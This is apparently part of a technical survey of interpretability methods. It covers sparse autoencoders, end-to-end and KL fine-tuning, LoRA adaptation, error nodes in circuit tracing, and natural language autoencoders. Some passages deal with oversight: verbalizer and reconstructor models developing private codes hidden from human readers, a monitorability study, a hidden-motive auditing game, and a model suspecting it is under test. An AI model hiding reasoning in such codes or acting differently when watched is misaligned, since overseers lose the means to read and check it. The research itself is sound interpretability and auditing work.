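End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long on GPT-2 small, and the difference can be much greater in other settings. Each training step needs two forward passes through the language model and one backward pass, about four times the computation of a single forward pass. Ordinary training can also stop the model at the SAE's layer, which halves the computation for a middle layer, and reuse the same activations for several SAEs. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, calculates that for six SAEs at a middle layer, end-to-end training could require 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 times as much computation to run the language model.

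He proposes to train on MSE as usual and bring in the predictions only at the end. In his main experiments this final stage covers the last 25 million of 500 million tokens and minimises

½(MSE + α × KL), with α = MSE / KL

The program recalculates α for every batch. If the MSE is 50 and the KL is 0.1, α is 500 and each term contributes 25 after the halving. The total stays at 50, so the sparsity penalty keeps its relative weight without further tuning. (The program has to treat α as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the KL would cancel out and have no effect.)

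This short fine-tuning stage reduced the delta loss by 20 to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 features, it matched or beat full end-to-end training when 40, 80 or 160 features were active, in about half the time. With 20 active features it did worse and hadn't converged. Karvonen also tried fine-tuning on KL alone. That preserved the predictions equally well but made the MSE much worse, so keeping the MSE term limits reconstruction error with almost no harm to the predictions.

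Another repair, a small linear layer after the SAE, achieved about 60% of the improvement by itself but added very little to an SAE that had already been fine-tuned. Even a rank-2 change to the SAE's weights, which is very restricted, achieved more than half. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on MSE share a simple, easily corrected source of error, though he doesn't identify it. Correcting it still leaves at least half of the delta loss.

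The effect on other tests is mixed. On SAEBench, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved on sparse probing and on RAVEL, which tests causal editing, but did worse on SCR. TopK SAEs changed less, improving on SCR and TPP but doing worse on RAVEL and unlearning. Chanin's audit found SCR and TPP invalid at their usual settings, so the changes on those two tests are weak evidence of improvement or harm.

The SAEs that Karvonen trained on KL and MSE from the start are more worrying. They matched the fine-tuned ones on loss but scored notably lower on RAVEL, absorption, SCR and TPP. One possible cause is that KL training has to process tokens in their original order, so each batch contains many similar activations. Karvonen also suggests that these SAEs may be closer to the model's real computations, which may be too entangled to score well on the benchmark. We can't tell from the scores which explanation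 is correct.

### Matrix factorisation with a prediction term

Non-negative matrix factorisation can take the same extra term. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, apply it to image classifiers. With activations A, coefficients U and feature directions V as before, their method minimises

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ KL(h(A) ‖ h(UVᵀ))

where h is the part of the classifier that turns activations into class probabilities. The standard update rules for NMF no longer work with this loss, so the program takes ordinary gradient steps and resets any negative numbers to zero.

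To show why the term is needed, they took images that ResNet-34 classified correctly and passed only the reconstructions to its last layer. With reconstructions from CRAFT, an earlier NMF method, accuracy on images of trains fell to 40%. For images of English springer spaniels, the top prediction stayed the same, but the KL divergence was high because the probabilities of the other classes had shifted.

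The averages for ResNet-34 on two image collections, with 25 concepts, show the same thing. ICE is another earlier NMF method.

| Method | MSE, ImageNet | KL, ImageNet | MSE, CelebA | KL, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.148 | 0.212 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.498 | 0.110 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.375 | 0.021 |

On ImageNet, the methods rank in exactly the opposite order by MSE as by KL. They also differ in how they divide up the images, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the KL term. Varying λ within FACE is a better test. A small value improved the scores that measure how much accuracy depends on the most important concepts, while very large values lowered them on ImageNet and on COCO, a third collection.

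By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities add up to at most √(2 KL). For FACE's KL of 0.220 on ImageNet, this limit is 0.66, so on average up to a third of the probability could still move from some classes to others. For its KL of 0.021 on CelebA, which had only four classes in this experiment, up to about a tenth of the probability could move.

FACE and CRAFT sometimes disagree, for instance about whether fur or the head matters most for recognising a rabbit. Bhusal and colleagues take FACE's answer as closer to the model's reasoning. The KL term makes that more plausible but doesn't establish it, because many factorisations could preserve the same predictions. The researchers also didn't test whether people find the concepts easier or harder to understand. One worry about end-to-end SAEs is that they could reproduce the model's output by a different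 route through later layers. That doesn't apply here, because only a linear layer and the conversion to probabilities follow the activations.

### Adapting the model to the dictionary

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the SAE as it is and adjust the language model around it. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. A layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W now computes

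Wx + ABx

where W stays fixed and A and B are thin matrices with few entries. Training adjusts only A and B, at most about 3% as many parameters as the model has, so that the predictions with the SAE spliced in approach those of the original model without it.

For Gemma Scope SAEs, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE. Changing earlier layers would alter the activations the SAE receives, which could change the number of active features. Training on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap, leaving a delta loss of 0.01 to 0.17. The improvement was greater for larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

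Chen and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs from scratch and compared training times. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE with an adapted model reached a loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, the adapted model's speed advantage shrank from tenfold at a loss of 2.73 to about twofold at 2.70, and only the end-to-end SAE reached a lower loss. The end-to-end SAEs may have been slower than necessary, because they were trained without tuning the learning rate.

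Adaptation helps most when several SAEs are in the model at once, since their errors compound. With seven SAEs spliced into Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. Researchers need to use several SAEs together when they want to trace how features in one layer affect features in another.

### Is it still the same model?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some purposes. But they point out that anyone who splices in an SAE is already studying an altered model, and that adaptation brings that model's predictions closer to the original's. The activations after the SAE also moved slightly closer to those of the original model, so the adapted layers don't seem to compute their predictions in a more roundabout way. Without the SAE, the adapted Gemma-2-2B scored 50.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 49.3%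 for the original.

But the adapted model can make closer predictions by guessing what the SAE dropped. Suppose the SAE drops a direction u that the next layer uses, and u is present at strength 1 on 80% of the tokens where a "legal language" feature is active. The adapted layer can learn to add 0.8 of u whenever that feature is active. As with the blended features that a low L0 produces, this lowers the average squared error on those tokens but adds an error on the 20% that lack u. Someone tracing the adapted model would find that the legal language feature drives an output that depends on u in the original model.

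Nobody has shown that the adapters work this way, but the idea is compatible with the finding that the loss got worse on 37% of tokens even though it improved on average. An adapter on the layer directly after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers, so the correction is probably fairly simple.

An SAE with a KL fine-tune could make the same guess by mixing some of u into its legal-language direction, but it would leave the model under study unchanged. In Karvonen's comparison on Gemma-2-2B, the fine-tuned SAE also did slightly better than adapters placed in every layer and much better than adapters placed only after the SAE. Fine-tuning the SAE is therefore the better choice for explaining an existing model with one SAE.

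The objection to adaptation would no longer apply if people used the adapted model, with its SAE in place, as the working system. But they would still lose some accuracy. On MMLU, splicing an SAE into Gemma-2-2B lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 44.2%, and adaptation raised it only to 45.8%.

### Keeping the error in the sum

A researcher can also accept the error and write it down. With e = a − â,

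a = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₖdₖ + e

If the program adds the reconstruction error e back to the reconstruction, the later layers receive exactly the original activation, so the model's output doesn't change. This is true for any dictionary, even a bad one. The PC1 bypass does something similar for one known direction, while e contains everything the dictionary missed.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use this to trace how a model produces a particular output. They treat the model as a network of nodes, one for each feature coefficient and one for each error vector, and estimate how much each node affects a chosen quantity m, such as the difference in log probability between "is" and "are". If g is the gradient of m with respect to the activation, then for small changes, the effect of replacing one activation with another splits into separate contributions:

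change in m ≈ Σ (change in cᵢ) × (g · dᵢ) + g · (change in e)

In the hand-worked example, a = (2, 2, 1), both coefficients are 2, and e = (0, 0.8, −0.6). Suppose m is linear with g = (1, 1, 0). The two features contribute 2 and 1.2, and the error contributes 0.8, for the correct total of 4. The error has one ninth of the activation's squared length but accounts for a fifth of the effect. If g were (0, 0.8, −0.6), the error would account for all of the effect.

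Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, and studied how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. They kept the nodes with the largest effects and replaced every other node with its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

However, those small circuits include error nodes. The errors made up only 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, but removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. Karvonen says the error node is often among the most important contributors in this kind of analysis.

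Ablating a few features still eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb form, even with every error left in place. So the errors contained something the computation needed, but they weren't enough for the task without the features. Marks and colleagues also noticed that errors accounted for a smaller share of the effect in circuits from better SAEs, and suggested using that share to measure an SAE's quality. Unlike MSE, this measure would weight each error by its effect on the behaviour under study.

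### Exact outputs from an incomplete explanation

Anthropic's attribution graphs apply the same idea to a whole model at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces every MLP block with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In an 18-layer model, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so it was harder than a test on ordinary text would be.

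Errors accumulate from layer to layer in this replacement, so when Ameisen and colleagues study one prompt, they measure the error at every layer and token and add it back as a constant. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model.

That exact match is not evidence for the features, because a dictionary with no features would also achieve it, with the error terms supplying every MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues note that the corrected replacement may still use different mechanisms from the original model to reach its output. They tested for this by changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects agreed with the graph. The results were generally qualitatively consistent, with some deviations.

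In these graphs, an error node has arrows leading out but none leading in. A researcher can trace an output back through features to the words of the prompt, but a path that reaches an error node stops there. The graph shows how strongly the error influenced a later feature, not what the error represented or which earlier features produced it. It leaves out how the original layer computed that part of its output.

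Error nodes hide more of the computation for some prompts and transcoders than for others, so a researcher should report their share of the effect with each graph. The researcher should also report any pruning, because the usual amount removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. Reducing the error before building the graph should help, and Karvonen expects his fine-tune to do so, but he hasn't tested it on circuits.

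### Editing a feature

Error terms also make it possible to edit one feature without splicing damage. To change a coefficient from cᵢ to cᵢ′, the program encodes the activation, changes that number, decodes, and adds the original error back:

a′ = â + (cᵢ′ − cᵢ)dᵢ + e = a + (cᵢ′ − cᵢ)dᵢ

The reconstruction cancels out, so the edit only adds a multiple of the feature direction to the original activation. If cᵢ′ equals cᵢ, the activation doesn't change. Without the error term e, the output would change even then, and a researcher could mistake the damage from splicing in the reconstruction for an effect of the feature.

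The Qwen Team used this form of steering. Chen and colleagues also steer by adding to the activation itself, in proportion to how far it already points along the feature direction. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for making attribution graphs, includes error nodes in its graphs and lets users set transcoder features to any value to test the graph's predictions.

An edit of this kind leaves e unchanged. Suppressing the "past tense" feature in the hand-worked example turns (2, 2, 1) into (2, 0.8, −0.6), which is the "legal language" part plus the error. If the error also contains information about tense, the later layers still receive it. So if an edit doesn't change the model's behaviour, the concept may be irrelevant, or the dictionary may have captured only part of it. Even if it does, the effect may understate the concept's influence.

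In one experiment, the information left in the reconstruction errors seems to have mattered little. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's profession 62% of the time and their gender 87% of the time. The researchers inspected the 67 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and ablated those. The answers then matched profession 88.5% of the time and gender 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the errors had given the classifier much usable information about gender, its answers should have continued to match gender more often.

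## What does reconstruction show when the explanation is written in words?

Researchers label an SAE's features after training, and the reconstruction doesn't use those labels, so a wrong label doesn't change the error. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has no dictionary and instead rebuilds each activation from a written explanation, so its reconstruction error seems to test the explanation itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) presented the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which Anthropic published in May.

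### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *activation verbalizer* gets a prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation a inserted in place of one token's initial vector. It writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The *activation reconstructor*, which is cut off at the layer the activation came from, reads only this explanation. A learned linear map with an offset turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction â. Training minimises the average of ‖a − â‖².

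Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length one. If the reconstruction also has length one, the squared error is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the activation and the reconstruction. Because of this scaling, an NLA's explained variance can't be compared directly with most of the SAE scores above.

The verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as input and writes nonsense without preparation, so training begins with a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, reads text snippets cut off at random points and lists the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the list. Explained variance after this stage is typically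 0.3 to 0.4.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The verbalizer writes explanations, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each, and training makes the explanations with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor is trained at the same time with ordinary gradient steps. Nobody has to supply correct explanations. Explained variance rises to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 graphics cards.

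The squared error does not measure whether the text is readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while explained variance increased. The reward therefore includes a penalty on the KL divergence between the verbalizer's next-token probabilities and those of its warm-started version. This keeps the explanations close to the style of Claude's lists, although their writing quality still declined during training. The penalty does not depend on whether the explanations are true.

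### How a false statement can score well

The reconstructor receives only the text, so if it rebuilds activations more accurately than always guessing the mean activation would, the text must carry information about them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, goes further and counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, because nobody can directly check what an activation encodes.

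*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose a text is about either a doctor or a lawyer, with equal probability, and this shifts the activation by +s or −s along one direction. The verbalizer names the right profession with probability p. The reconstructor can't check the claim, so it moves its output by some amount ms towards the named profession. The average squared error along this direction is

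s² [p(1 − m)² + (1 − p)(1 + m)²]

This is smallest at m = 2p − 1, where it equals 4p(1 − p)s².

| How often the claim is right | Best m | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 |
| Three times in four | 0.5 | 0.75s² |
| Half the time | 0 | s² |
| Never | −1 | 0 |

Leaving the profession out also gives an error of s². Naming one at random is no worse, because the reconstructor learns to ignore it. A verbalizer that names the right profession three times in four has a lower error than one that omits it, so training rewards stating guesses as facts. A verbalizer that is always wrong has the same error as one that is always right, because the reconstructor learns to reverse the claim.

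### Private codes

That last case is a private code, a convention that the two models share and a human reader doesn't know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by rewriting explanations before the reconstructor read them. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. Condensing them to two or three sentences reduced it much more, but condensing also removes information. The researchers think codes would probably appear with enough further training.

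Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had an outside model reword the explanations from one released NLA. The rewording worsened reconstruction only 2.1% as much as swapping in the explanation of a different activation did.

Such tests can detect a code that depends on wording, such as an odd adjective or the order of the points, but not one in which "doctor" stands for lawyer, because a paraphrase or a French translation would still refer to a doctor.

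*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested for this second kind. The texts came from fixed templates, so the truth of every claim was known exactly. In all five runs of standard training, small NLAs developed codes, which were false statements that the reconstruction depended on. Dingeto then swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained on those NLAs' explanations. In the parts of the template with codes, the share of false statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their influence. One code used a detail that appeared in the text after the point where the activation was taken, so the activation couldn't have contained it.

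These were toy models, and codes may be less common in large NLAs that start from fluent summaries. But the swap is a stronger test than paraphrasing. Dingeto removed the codes in the toy setting by training the model under study so that simple linear classifiers could read chosen facts from its activations. However, this changes the model and covers only facts chosen in advance.

### Invented details

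Explanations from Anthropic's NLAs include some false claims. For a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, one explanation included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims and check each against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the topic. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

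The researchers also deleted claims from the explanations one at a time. Deleting true claims raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify false claims in a single text. Repetition in the explanations of neighbouring tokens was a better sign that a claim was true. Anthropic advises reading explanations for their themes and confirming findings by other methods.

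Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found higher rates than this advice might suggest. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an explanation offered three other names. Some unsupported claims may be reasonable predictions of what comes next, so the share of plainly false claims is probably lower.

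When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, explained variance rose together with a combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Yet the explanations also became more informative. The researchers asked a judge model questions about a text, such as who lent the book when Alice lends one to Bob. They gave the judge either the explanation of that text or the explanation of a similar text with a different answer. At first, the correct answer was 2 to 3 times as probable with the right explanation as with the wrong one. After a few hundred training steps, it was 3 to 11 times as probable.

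Dingeto measured how much the reconstruction score depends on individual claims. On ordinary web text, the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims to a false alternative, and only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. However, this test misses many claims that matter. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The score stayed high when the explanations were paraphrased and fell sharply when their content words were masked, so it seems to reflect the gist. Linear classifiers recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the gist, so the activations may not have contained many of the details for the verbalizer to report.

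Denamganaï found a similar split. The reconstructor matched an activation with its own explanation rather than another activation's in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same explanation with one claim falsified, it matched the activation with the original only 60% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not clearly better than guessing. The test also assumes the NLA's original explanation is true, which is doubtful given how many claims are invented.

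### Different warm starts, similar scores

A robustness study posted on the Alignment Forum in mid-2026 tested how much the explanations depend on Claude's warm-start texts. The researchers trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's code and a fifth as many documents. With the usual prompt, explained variance reached 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75. They then changed what Claude wrote and kept the rest of the training the same.

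In one version, every warm-start text ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of its 780 steps. In another version, the prompt asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into each description. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned Carthage. Explanations have limited space, and remarks that don't vary with the activation waste it.

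The third prompt asked for statements that were related to the text but false. After the warm start, the reconstructor explained 33% of the variance from these texts, compared with 61% from normal ones. Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of this gap, but the claims remained false. Claude Opus 4.8 judged them against 1,000 new texts:

| Warm-start texts | Final explained variance | Claims judged true, before → after reinforcement learning |
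|---|---|---|
| Claude's usual descriptions | 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

Accuracy thus differed tenfold while explained variance differed by 0.02. One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. Lin and Chanin (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that, in NLAs released for open models, the last of three paragraphs describes the final token and the first two cover the wider context. When the robustness study used only the last paragraph for the warm start, explained variance still reached 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the topic in a way the reconstructor could learn to decode.

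In reply to a reader's question, one of the researchers tested a warm start in which the verbalizer learned to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it. Given the exact quotation, the reconstructor explained 81% of the variance. But the verbalizer quoted badly, and the round trip explained only 19%, compared with 35% for a normal warm start. Reinforcement learning again raised the figure, this time to 67%, the same as for the standard NLA trained alongside it. The explanations were invented passages, often on the right theme and ending in the right word. The researcher called this a quick experiment and had limited confidence in it.

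All of these results come from one small model. The study cites much better accuracy for Anthropic's NLA on Claude Opus 4.6, where the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. That NLA's explained variance was 0.61, lower than in any of the Qwen runs above.

### True details that earn no reward

Squared error also barely rewards a verbalizer for mentioning a true detail that has little effect on the activation. In the doctor and lawyer example, if s² is a thousandth of the total variance, naming the right profession every time adds only 0.001 to the explained variance. Like an SAE's reconstruction error, the detail could still determine the model's answer.

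Lek and colleagues show that some information in an explanation does not lower the reconstruction error. If μ is the average of the activations that fit a given text, the lowest possible expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The word "horizontal" rules out the last two, but the remaining two still average to zero, so the lowest possible expected error stays at 2.

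Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the text to help remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the word "horizontal" is now enough to identify the original as (1, 0). On three models, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, and the explanations stayed about as useful. Like the old objective, the new one doesn't directly reward truth.

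Omissions are harder to measure than fabricated details, because nobody has a complete list of what an activation contains. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the explanations for neighbouring tokens didn't mention this. Either those activations didn't encode the suspicion or the verbalizer left it out.

### Informativeness and behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested informativeness on five tasks where they knew what an explanation should contain. Scores rose with training on all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. For Opus 4.6, accuracy in classifying texts from their explanations increased from 83% to 86%. The Opus NLA had the lowest explained variance of the three but did best on four of the five tasks. A language model that read the original text would do well on all of them, so the tasks mainly show whether an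 NLA improves during training.

In a harder test, an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The agent succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

The main evidence about behaviour comes from editing explanations, not from splicing scores such as delta loss. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentions rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words to mouse words, reconstructed both versions, and added the difference to the original activation:

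a′ = a + α‖a‖ (â_edited − â_original) / ‖â_edited − â_original‖

This produced a mouse rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common, even though the edit didn't name an answer. But the model's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the experiment didn't replicate on Anthropic's public service.

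Like steering with an SAE feature, these edits leave the original activation in place, including everything the explanation missed. The researchers also tried replacing the activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but in Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA came from the layer where earlier work had located the planned rhyme. Even then, they replaced the activation at only one token and left all the others intact. If every token's activation were replaced with a reconstruction, the later layers would lack the 20 to 40% of the variance that the text fails to recover.
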